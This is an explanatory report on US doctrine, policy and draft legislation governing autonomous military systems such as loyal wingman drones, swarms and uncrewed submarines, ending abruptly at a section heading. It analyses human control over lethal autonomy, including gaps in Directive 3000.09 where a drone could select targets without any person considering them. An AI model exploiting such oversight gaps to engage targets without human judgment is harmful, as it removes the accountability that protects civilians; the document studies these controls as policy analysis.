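# Military Doctrine for Loyal Wingman Drones, Drone Swarms, Unmanned Submarines and Ground Robots

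## What the machines are and what a doctrine has to settle

Military doctrine is an armed force's published guidance on how its units should fight. Commanders use it to plan and train, but it is not law. Several armed forces are now buying uncrewed combat aircraft, small drones, submarines and ground vehicles, and the software in some of them can find a target, follow it and work out how to hit it. The people who write doctrine, policy and orders therefore have to decide which parts of an attack a person must still carry out, and what happens when there are too many machines for people to watch or the radio link fails.

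In 2026 the US Air Force separately tested parts of a scenario in which a fighter pilot's armed drone, flying some miles ahead, detects an aircraft that may be hostile. In July a YFQ-44A Fury, a drone built by Anduril, fired a missile at a target that existed only as data. New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* reports that software found the target, locked on and computed an intercept course, a supervisor on the ground gave the order to fire, and the software then handled the release. In October an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A broad orders in flight, and the drone's software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks, according to Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*.

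If the two events were combined in a real war, it would not be obvious who may authorise force. In July it was the supervisor on the ground, but it could be the F-22 pilot, a controller in a radar aircraft or a general at headquarters. It would also be unclear who commands the machine, since the pilot directing it for an hour may belong to a different unit or service from the officer who sent it. A doctrine also has to settle where the machine may fly, what it may treat as a target and how long an approval lasts.

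In its official account of the July firing, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the U.S. Air Force promises that these drones "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that the decision to release stays with a human operator. In the same statement, Gen. Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's most critical weapon programmes, praises the drone's ability to run the firing sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters". These claims can both be true if a person decides to shoot and software does the rest. But how much that decision covers depends on the parameters, which the statement does not specify.

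### Four kinds of machine

A loyal wingman is an uncrewed combat aircraft that flies missions with crewed aircraft and takes tasks from them. It can carry missiles and sensors forward of the pilot, map targets, jam radars or give enemy air defences too many targets to shoot at. *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen* (Hayhurst, Covas-Smith and Harris, 2025) describes these uses for a war with China. The American programme is called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, or CCA, and its drones are jets. The weapon in the July test was an inert AIM-120, a medium-range air-to-air missile, according to *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026). The Air Force awarded the first production contracts to Anduril and General Atomics in June 2026. It wants 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032 and 1,000 eventually.

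A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, so that a person directs the group rather than each drone. The drones are usually small and cheap. Some carry cameras or jammers, and others carry an explosive charge that goes off when the drone hits its target. In January 2025, Sweden's armed forces and the manufacturer Saab announced a swarm programme with software that should let soldiers control up to 100 drones at once.

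Unmanned submarines, which navies call unmanned or uncrewed underwater vehicles (UUVs), range from torpedo-sized survey craft to boats as long as a bus. They map the seabed, hunt for mines and listen for ships, and the larger ones have room for mines or torpedoes. Seawater blocks most radio, so operators can't contact them for much of a mission. In September 2025, Australia ordered a fleet of Ghost Sharks, a large type made by Anduril, for surveillance and strike.

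Armed ground robots are wheeled or tracked vehicles that carry a machine gun, a grenade launcher or anti-tank missiles. Unarmed ones haul supplies and clear obstacles. Ground robots work closer to soldiers and civilians than the other three types of machine. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the acting Secretary of the US Army, Adam Telle, told the service on 1 October 2026 to speed up the fielding of autonomous combat vehicles and breaching systems by fiscal year 2028. Breaching systems open a path through minefields and barriers.

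### The steps of an attack

Airmen call the sequence of steps in an attack the kill chain. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, lists six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the last public edition of the all-service targeting doctrine, uses the same names. The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) records that the Air Force reissued its targeting publication in May 2026 with 50 revised definitions and new requirements on civilian harm. The steps below follow the previous edition.

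| Step | What happens | Where a person can stand |
|---|---|---|
| Find | A sensor detects something that might be a target | A commander decides beforehand what the sensors look for and which targets matter most |
| Fix | Analysts or software identify it and establish its position | A person confirms the identification |
| Track | Sensors follow it; if they lose it, the fix step starts again | A person notices that the situation has changed |
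| Target | Staff choose a weapon, check the no-strike list, the rules of engagement and the likely harm to civilians, and seek approval | Someone with the authority to engage approves or refuses |
| Engage | The order reaches the operator, who attacks | The operator confirms that the target is hostile, then fires or holds fire |
| Assess | Sensors collect evidence of the result | A commander decides whether to attack again |

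Approval is part of the target step, which can take the longest, according to doctrine. But the step can take almost no time when the aircraft that detects a target can also attack it. In that case, find and fix may happen nearly together, and approval may not need lengthy coordination. The Air Force gives armed remotely piloted aircraft and jets with targeting pods as examples. A loyal wingman with a radar and two missiles also fits this description.

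When an attack is approved also depends on whether it was planned in advance. For a target in the day's air tasking order, the schedule that assigns missions to aircraft, approval comes early. The joint force commander, who leads the forces of all services in an operation, approves the missions, and the air commander passes the authority to engage to the operators who carry them out. For a target that turns up later, the U.S. Air Force advises commanders to delegate that authority to whichever command post has the best picture of the situation. That post may pass it to aircrew, with criteria they must meet before releasing a weapon. Certain sensitive targets need a decision from above the joint force commander. These rules depend on who the operator is, which is clear for a bomber. For a wingman, it could be the pilot in the nearby fighter or the supervisor on the ground.

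NATO's version of the steps adds one, exploit, before assess. In a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2016), Italy maintained that forces are required to identify the target during the mission only when the attack is unplanned, and that they do so in the fix step. On that reading, a machine sent against a planned target may act on an identification that people made well before launch, and the commander decides whether anyone checks it again.

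### In, on and out of the loop

Three labels describe the person's role in an attack. A person in the loop must approve each engagement, as in the July test. A person on the loop watches and can stop the machine, which attacks if the person does nothing. Air defence systems in automatic mode are the standard example. Hayhurst and colleagues explain that these systems fire at incoming threats by themselves while operators supervise and can abort. When the person is out of the loop, the machine attacks and nobody can approve or stop it.

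These labels apply to individual functions rather than whole machines. The Fury's software flew the aircraft in October without anyone approving each turn, but in July a person had to approve the shot. Whether the Fury has a human in the loop therefore depends on the function. An unmanned submarine could likewise navigate for weeks with nobody in contact and still need permission to fire.

"Semi-autonomous" causes the same confusion. *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Teaming Operations* (Penney, 2022) applies the word to aircraft that need some human interaction to carry out a mission. United States policy applies it to weapons intended to engage only targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. An aircraft can fit Penney's description whether or not its weapons fit the policy's. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need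 an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) treats the lack of an agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons" as a critical gap now that the Pentagon is putting AI into them.

The way people use a system can also drift from what its label describes. The American Patriot air defence system had a human in the loop, yet it was involved in a series of attacks on friendly aircraft. Hayhurst and colleagues attribute these attacks to excessive trust in the system, which in their view made the Patriot a fully autonomous weapon in all but name. The causes they list for such incidents include too little time to deliberate, poor understanding of the system and inadequate training, and adding more approval steps would not fix any of these.

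American doctrine is moving along this scale. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg reviewed the text, and its report, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, quotes a new chapter that anticipates a shift from systems "in which a human initiates actions" to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That is a step from in the loop to on the loop. The chapter adds that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This does not strictly conflict with the chapter, because the official was describing present practice and the chapter describes a possible future. The chapter also does not authorize anyone to field a completely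 autonomous weapon, because doctrine cannot grant that permission.

### Law, policy, doctrine and rules of engagement

States make the law of war through treaties and custom, and their legislatures add statutes. The law of war binds states and everyone who fights for them, and no commander can waive it. In 2026 a US Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The rules are not binding unless Congress enacts them.

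Policy comes from a government or its defence ministry, which can change it without a vote. The main American text is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. It binds the Pentagon's own personnel and requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In June 2026 President Trump gave the department 90 days to update the directive. British forces have a different standard, "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The promise that a person will decide every CCA weapon release covers only that programme, and Pentagon policy contains no general ban on weapons that select their own targets.

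The armed forces write their own doctrine. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues it for all the American services together, and in the Air Force the LeMay Center develops it under the authority of the Chief of Staff. Commanders follow it unless they judge that circumstances demand something else. The preface to *Joint Publication (JP) 3-60, Joint Targeting*, in The Black Vault's archive copy, states that the publication is not intended to restrict how a joint force commander organises the force and carries out the mission. Allied doctrine is even less binding on American officers. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Targeting* (2013), a superseded edition, those serving in a coalition were to follow its doctrine if the United States had ratified it, and otherwise only where it was consistent with American law, regulations and doctrine. New subjects often first appear in a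 less formal kind of document. In April 2025 the Air Force published Doctrine Note 25-1 on AI, which discusses human-machine teaming and is meant to bridge existing policies and coming operational needs, according to ExecutiveGov (2025).

Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders that set when, where, how and against whom military units may use force. The president or a military commander with the proper authority issues them, either for a particular operation or as standing rules. They bind everyone in the operation, and the U.S. Air Force holds the air commander's staff, the subordinate headquarters and the aircrews or operators jointly responsible for compliance. ROE can be much stricter than the law, but they can never authorise what the law forbids.

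Confusing the layers leads to errors. A no-strike list, for instance, names places and people that forces must not attack. Some are on it because the law protects them, others because a government would find an attack politically damaging. One member state objected to NATO's targeting doctrine on this ground and wanted it "crystal clear" that not every attack on a listed entity breaks the law. Similarly, a drone that fired without the promised approval would breach the Air Force's commitment and probably its orders, but whether it also broke the law would depend on what the missile hit and what the people responsible knew.

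### Mission command and the two kinds of control

Western armed forces practise mission command, which means they expect subordinates to act on a commander's intent when detailed orders are missing or out of date. The U.S. Air Force describes it as centralised command, distributed control and decentralised execution, and adopted it because an enemy will probably be able to disrupt communications. Military Times, reporting on the service's 2023 mission command doctrine, gave the example of a helicopter squadron that asked for orders on 11 September 2001 and was told, "Go help Americans." The crews headed for the Pentagon and the World Trade Center. Subordinates must still stay within their commander's legal authorities, so a captain cut off from headquarters may not approve a strike that the commander could not have approved.

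A drone that has lost its link is cut off in much the same way, but people have to make its judgments in advance, whereas mission command leaves them to the subordinate on the spot. Gen. CQ Brown, then the Air Force's chief of staff, based mission command on clear intent, shared understanding and trust. A person who knows why a bridge matters can recognize when that reason no longer applies, but software works from the parameters that people set before the link failed.

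United States joint doctrine also distinguishes two degrees of authority over a unit. Operational control is the authority to organise and employ forces, assign them tasks, set their objectives and give the direction necessary for the mission. Tactical control is narrower and covers the detailed direction of movements and manoeuvres needed for an assigned task. A commander with operational control also has tactical control and can delegate it to another commander.

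Suppose the Air Force lends four Furies to a naval task force for a day. The Air Force commander keeps operational control. The naval commander receives tactical control, which is enough to send the drones to a patrol area and turn them round, but not to reorganise the unit. An air commander who wants aircraft back can redirect those under his or her operational or tactical control. For others, the U.S. Air Force advises that the commander of the component concerned should approve the request. Commanders delegate the authority to engage separately from both kinds of control, so an officer who can move a drone may have no right to fire its missile.

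## How United States policy sorts weapons and decides who must approve them

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest public text of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, sets the department's rules for weapons that can select their own targets. It sorts weapons mainly by whether a person or the weapon selects the target. Senior officials must approve some weapons before the department develops them and again before troops can use them in operations. The directive does not ban any type of weapon or require a person to approve each shot.

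News reports often get both points wrong, according to the Congressional Research Service's briefing *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Human judgment over the use of force means that people decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not that they control it manually. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into an area for an hour, knowing what it will attack and what else is there, may have exercised enough judgment even though nobody approved the individual shots. Whether it is enough depends on the case, because the American government has deliberately not fixed what counts as an "appropriate" level of judgment. In a 2018 white paper, it called the word "a flexible term" and said the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

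The 2023 text of the directive does not require a human operator to always be in the loop, and much of it sets out how to approve weapons that attack without one. Pentagon officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes one who claimed in June 2026 that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

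### Who selects the target

A planner first has to check whether the directive applies. It does not cover mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand, cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. A wingman that carries only cameras is therefore outside the directive, however autonomous it is, but arming it with a missile would bring it under the directive. The exclusion of mines matters at sea because a torpedo can lie in wait for a ship much as a mine does.

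The directive sorts all other weapons mainly by who or what selects the target. It defines target selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. An operator selects the targets for a semi-autonomous weapon. The software may still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer the missile. The July test of the YFQ-44A fits this description because a supervisor gave the order to fire.

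An autonomous weapon's software also selects the target, and the weapon attacks without further action by an operator. The weapon still counts as autonomous if someone is watching and can stop it. The directive calls such a weapon operator-supervised, and its operators must be able to end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

Operators can select a specific group of targets, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla, instead of selecting each target individually. They can't select a general class of targets or a type of target, such as one model of tank or aircraft.

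Some homing missiles lock on only after launch, so the operator cannot confirm what the seeker has found. These still count as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only the selected targets when it switches on. A weapon's category therefore depends on how crews use it as well as on its hardware and code.

### Exemptions and the two reviews

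Every weapon under the directive needs realistic testing, trained operators, a legal review and controls that operators can understand. The senior review comes on top of these. Four kinds of weapon do not need it:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks and select only materiel, meaning equipment, as targets;
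- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, also against materiel only;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is looser than the one for crewed platforms because it does not mention sudden or massed attacks. This could matter for loyal wingmen, which may fly in groups. The text does not make clear whether the exemption would cover a supervised drone that pursued an enemy fighter by itself because the fighter threatened another drone.

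All other autonomous weapons need approval from three officials at each of two reviews. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The third official is the under secretary responsible for research in the first review and the under secretary responsible for buying and maintaining equipment in the second.

| What they verify | Before formal development | Before fielding |
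|---|---|---|
| Third official | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment |
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of it | Demonstrations with the weapon, its controls, doctrine and training have confirmed this |
| Time and place | The weapon will finish attacks within the period and area its commander intends, or else stop or go back to the operator | No separate item |
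| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use take account of it | No separate item |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, and so is monitoring for changes in surroundings, data or use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | Tests have assessed performance and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct it |
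| Operators | No separate item | They have adequate training, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off |
| AI | Plans exist to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI | Its use will follow those principles |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a further review |

The directive gives no numbers for these items. How reliable a weapon must be depends on what a mistaken attack could do, and how long and how far it may search for targets depends on its commander's intent. "Minimizing" failures means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still accomplishing the mission. The definition explicitly does not require the Pentagon to reach the lowest possible risk by never attacking anything.

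In a major programme, formal development begins at Milestone B, a decision point after the early technology work, so a service can do a good deal of research before it needs the first approval. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, including prototypes that troops take on operations. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding.

The service that wants a weapon largely makes the first decision about whether it needs the senior review. The services submit the weapons that need approval, and Pentagon acquisition rules are supposed to make them document any claim that a weapon is exempt, once before formal development and again before fielding. A working group of policy, legal, testing and AI staff can advise on whether a weapon needs the review, but the directive provides for this when a service or another Pentagon body asks. A service that is confident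 in a doubtful classification might therefore never ask for the group's advice.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, at the request of any official who takes part in it. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. A waiver removes only the senior review, so the law of war and the requirement for human judgment still apply. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver, and an earlier act requires a yearly report through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed or is developing such weapons.

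### Four missions, one procedure

The directive's flow chart has four questions, and a yes to any of them exempts a weapon from the senior review. One question combines two grounds for exemption: an earlier approval already covers the weapon, or the Pentagon intends to use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon. The other three correspond to the remaining exemptions. Suppose no earlier approval covers any of the weapons below.

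| Mission | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| A wingman attacks one enemy flight that a pilot has selected | Semi-autonomous | No, if the wingman has no autonomous mode |
| The same wingman attacks any aircraft of a given model in an area | Autonomous | Yes, before formal development and before fielding |
| A crewed ship's defences fire at incoming missiles while an operator supervises | Autonomous, operator-supervised | No, because of the exemption for defence |
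| A swarm jams radars and does nothing else | Autonomous, if it selects the radars itself | No, because the force is non-lethal and non-kinetic |

The wingman changes category between the two missions, although the aircraft, missile and software may be identical. On the first mission, the pilot has decided which aircraft the drone may attack, and the software works out how. On the second, the pilot has approved only a description of the aircraft it may attack. If a fifth aircraft of the right model enters the area half an hour later, the software selects it as a target, as the directive defines selection, and attacks it without any person having considered that aircraft.

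The second mission would be exempt again if the drone found an aircraft of the right model, showed it to the pilot and waited for a decision. The pilot would then be selecting each target, which would make the weapon semi-autonomous. If the pilot only watched the drone and could stop it, the weapon would be operator-supervised. The mission would still not be exempt, because operator-supervised weapons are exempt only when they are defending something.

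An aircraft built for both missions needs the senior review, because the exemption covers only semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode. The Air Force would still need the review even if it promised to use the autonomous mode rarely.

The ship's defences are unusual because they are exempt from review even though they may fire at several missiles without anyone approving a shot. Incoming missiles leave little time to decide. The exemption covers only materiel targets, so it would lapse if the navy wanted the system to select people, and it would also lapse if the operator could no longer intervene. The jamming swarm is exempt from review even without a supervisor, but it would need review if a few of its drones carried explosives to destroy the radars and the swarm selected the radars itself.

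Combatant commanders, the generals and admirals who lead American forces in a region such as the Pacific, must respect these categories in war. They must use a weapon in line with its design, testing, certification, operator training and approval. Without specific approval, they may not use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions. If the Air Force fielded the wingman as a semi-autonomous weapon, a commander who wanted it to hunt a particular model of bomber could not just load a new mission file. The commander would have to ask the three officials in Washington for approval, or the Deputy Secretary for a waiver.

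Anduril's Altius drones may be a real example of a weapon whose users limit it in this way. Tan describes them as able to carry out a whole mission while an operator supervises, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still decides whether to attack each potential target.

The first two missions are hard to separate because groups don't stay together. In Tan's example, a brigade launches a swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft detected 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the swarm arrives. Tan considers it uncertain whether the swarm may now search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and whether anyone could hold the commander responsible if it then attacked unlawfully.

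An enemy flight could split up and mix with others far more quickly than tanks can. The directive does not specify how long a selection lasts or what level of confidence the software needs to match an aircraft to the original group. On a strict reading, the drone must be able to identify an aircraft as one of those the pilot chose. If it can confirm only that the aircraft is the right model, it has moved from the first mission to the second, possibly without the pilot knowing.

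### The order to rewrite the directive

Trump ordered the update in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June. The memorandum sets the 90-day deadline and requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year, whereas the previous update came more than ten years after the original.

The memorandum gives little detail on what should change. The new text must account for how quickly AI is changing and ensure "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command. It must also fit the administration's wider AI policy, which calls for both eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and using only AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Officials could cite this policy to support either a shorter senior review or more testing.

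The deadline was 3 September 2026, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. An unpublished one may exist. The April revision of the joint targeting doctrine, for instance, became public only when Bloomberg reported it in June. The defence act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the reasons, so Congress could learn of a new text before the public does. For now, outsiders can check a weapon only against the 2023 version.

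Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, told NOTUS that the Pentagon might rush out a policy without thinking through the consequences, and that taking people out of the decision would make it easier to go to war. Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for the directive's last update as a Pentagon official under President Biden, was less concerned. He expects the military to insist on reliable weapons whatever the directive says, and he thinks its current wording can accommodate new technology. But he would like Congress to write the human role in decisions about force into law, so that a later administration could not undo it with a new directive.

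### What Congress might put into law

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, had already put Congress under pressure to act. The Pentagon wanted unrestricted access to the company's models, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons. It considered the models too unreliable for such weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude or any other frontier model inside an autonomous weapon.

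The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill on 10 June. Arms Control Today reports that the draft would write the existing review process into law and urge the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. It would also create a repository for data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and forbid using AI or autonomy to decide whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft essentially bans lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment".

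How much that ban restricts depends on the meaning of a phrase it borrows from the directive. The committee tried to make the phrase more specific. Weapons would have to allow supervision, intervention and manual control, give operators enough data to monitor them, and keep records of how they selected targets. These requirements cover what the machine must be able to do, but they would not establish when a person has to step in or how many weapons one person may supervise.

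The draft largely follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill departs from the directive in several ways. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering would verify weapons alone before prototyping or formal development, and in consultation with the Vice Chairman before fielding. The policy under secretary, who now takes part in both reviews, would have no vote. A verification would last three years, and weapons that had passed or avoided an earlier review would need the new one.

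Coons and Reed also divide "appropriate levels of human judgment" into two levels, but define them by how dangerous a failure would be. Level 1 weapons pose little or no risk to human life if they fail, and Level 2 weapons pose a moderate or high risk. Both levels have the same review requirements, so a weapon's level does not change the amount of human involvement.

The bill is stricter about supervision than the directive, because it would require personnel to "consistently monitor" deployed autonomous weapons that use AI. A weapon without continuous monitoring could still be exempted from the new rules if the Secretary found, after a review, that it was safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. The Secretary would then have to notify the congressional defence committees, any of which could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days. This provision could matter a great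 deal for machines that spend long periods out of contact.

In the House, two Democrats and a Republican introduced a separate bill in July. It would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). If the "or" means that oversight alone is enough, the wingman that hunts a particular model of aircraft could comply while a pilot merely watched. A stricter provision would require commanders, for the first five years, to check AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI. Missile defence would be exempt.

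None of this was law by mid-November. The House and Senate still had to negotiate a common defence bill and pass it, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain after elections that will give Democrats control of both chambers.

### Whether targeting software is a weapon

The directive applies to weapon systems, which people tend to picture as drones or missiles. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande want the rewrite to broaden that picture. In *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, they argue that the decision to kill is moving into software that combines data from many sensors, assigns targets and chooses when to strike and with which weapon. If such software can select and engage targets without an operator, it meets the directive's test for autonomy, and a review that examines only the drone would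 miss the software making the decision.

Bondar and Mande's main evidence comes from Ukraine, where drones carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone and coordinates them with Delta, software that merges feeds from drones, satellites and acoustic sensors, and keeps drones out of one another's way. This shows how much a modern force depends on such software, but not that the software already selects targets and attacks by itself. In the typical strike mission they describe, three to six people work on each drone and a commander decides whether to attack. Bondar and Mande expect software to take over that decision soon, so their proposal mostly prepares for that.

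The proposal would modestly extend the definition of an autonomous weapon system to any agent, whether inside a munition or running as software that commands one, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It also describes the directive as then covering any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which is much broader. A program that suggests targets to an analyst would fit this description but not the formal definition, because its suggestions can lead to a kill but it does not engage anything, and an officer may reject them. The broader description might also cover software that plans routes or sorts intelligence reports. Three of the Pentagon's most senior officials would then have to review all of these programs twice, which they could not sensibly do.

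Tan would keep the basic categories but have the update clarify how narrowly a specific target group must be defined, and where AI agents belong if they plan and carry out several steps of an operation. Tan accepts that autonomy may in future lie more in a network of connected platforms than in any single weapon, which would make definitions centred on the weapon harder to apply. Tan therefore disagrees with Bondar and Mande mainly about how much to change now.

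Tan's approach fits the weapons the Pentagon is now buying and would settle the cases of the scattered tanks and the enemy flight. But it would do little about software that feeds bad information to people who then approve a strike. According to NOTUS, American forces mistakenly hit a girls' school early in the war with Iran that they had labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. Published accounts do not establish what part AI played, but a senior review of the weapon would probably not have prevented the mistake, because the problem was the information used to choose the target.

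Congress could regulate advisory targeting software without classifying it as a weapon. The Coons-Reed bill would subject "artificial intelligence capabilities" to the same reviews as autonomous weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that a provision in the House's draft defence bill would instead require guidelines for AI that supports or recommends decisions on the use of force, including target development. Guidelines seem the better fit for software that only advises, because they would regulate the programs used to produce target lists and reserve senior review for systems that can attack.

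### Whether the Pentagon follows its own guidance

A procedure on paper also needs people to carry it out. On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a review of military AI projects. It surveyed ten officials working on ten of them, out of more than 300. The projects include tools that identify targets automatically, process surveillance and help with tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* gives the main answers:

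- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment.
- Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment.

Most of the officials had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some of the projects were at an early stage. The first answer is not necessarily bad news either, since a team that looks for risks should find some. The answer about monitoring is more worrying, because the tenets encourage monitoring and Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons that need the senior review to have a monitoring regime before they are fielded.

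Still, the survey does not show that the Pentagon has broken the directive. GAO asked about six tenets in a 2021 memo, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, distinguished that memo from a binding department instruction. Some of the ten projects may not be weapons, and none is known to be an autonomous weapon that needed senior approval.

Ten answers are too few to establish how common the problems are. Even if GAO had chosen the projects at random, a result of four in ten would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 12 to 74 percent for the true share. The officials were also describing their own projects and may have judged them generously. The survey does establish that some teams are building military AI to requirements that, by their own account, do not match the department's guidance.

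In 2023 the Pentagon authorised ten positions for the division that helps teach its staff about responsible AI. Only three were filled in February 2026, and GAO considered it unlikely that the Pentagon would fill the other seven. GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the shortage and define more clearly the duties and meeting schedule of the office that oversees these rules. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October.

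## Turning rules of engagement and the law of war into limits on a machine

A weapon that has passed every review in Washington still needs orders before anyone may use it. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires people who authorise, direct or operate autonomous weapons to follow the law of war and the applicable rules of engagement (ROE). Lawyers and officers wrote both for people, who can interpret them, but software needs coordinates, times, lists and thresholds. Someone has to convert the rules into that form before the machine leaves, and the conversion loses some of their meaning.

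### How a unit gets its rules

The main American text is the standing rules of engagement, which the Secretary of Defense approves and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues. The June 2005 version was still current when *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter in a handbook for US Army lawyers, came out. Much of that version is secret, but the Department of Defense (2023) released a redacted copy after a freedom of information request.

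Commanders adapt the standing rules to a mission with numbered "supplemental measures". Measures 001 to 099 need the Secretary's approval, and 100 to 199 need a combatant commander's. Lower commanders may use the rest unless a superior withholds them. According to *Rules of Engagement*, measures in the first two groups generally permit something otherwise restricted, while those left to lower commanders only restrict. A commander who tightens rules the Secretary has approved must tell the Secretary.

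A unit that wants more authority sends a numbered request up the chain of command. In a sample message in the standing rules, a task force troubled by crime asks to use riot control agents, including pepper spray, to protect its people and buildings. The approval has its own serial number and refers to the request, and staff must make sure the whole force uses only the latest version. With drones, that means updating the files on the machines as well as briefing the crews.

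The American rules are permissive, so a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a measure restricts it or it needs approval from above. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), a guide for any country's forces, takes the opposite approach. Commanders must assume that they may not take any action that the rules don't cover, except in self-defence. The Sanremo default suits software better because a program can't see, as an officer can, that a permitted attack would be foolish. It needs a list of what it may do, and it is safer if everything else is forbidden.

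Drafters using the Sanremo handbook pick rules from numbered series and fill in blanks for the area, the type of force or the distance. They can also "retain" a rule, which then has no effect until a named commander activates it for a single case, a period, an area or a mission. The later *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook* is another guide for drafting national and multinational rules.

None of the Sanremo series is devoted to uncrewed or autonomous systems. The released American rules for operations abroad mention unmanned aircraft as possible targets. Under these rules, US forces should consider whether an object in the air is an aircraft or an unmanned vehicle before firing on it in self-defence. The redacted passages may contain more. General rules on force still apply to whoever uses a drone, but drafters have no ready-made wording for what the drone may do by itself.

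In *A Human-Centric Framework*, published by the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) finds a similar gap in Pentagon policy. The policy explains how to get an autonomous weapon approved but gives commanders little guidance on using it. Deveraux wants the Pentagon to certify the people who plan these missions, settle which commanders may launch the weapons, investigate mistakes and make staffs work through a checklist of restrictions. In Deveraux's view, a trained staff that has planned a lawful attack has already exercised the human judgment that policy requires.

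Deveraux also argues that a human is always in the loop, because people design the weapon, give it a mission and choose when and where to use it. But this is equally true of a minefield, which Deveraux cites as a precedent. The argument shows that someone is responsible for the weapon, but not that the staff could foresee what it would encounter. A checklist is only useful if it makes the staff consider what the weapon could encounter.

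### What the law leaves to people

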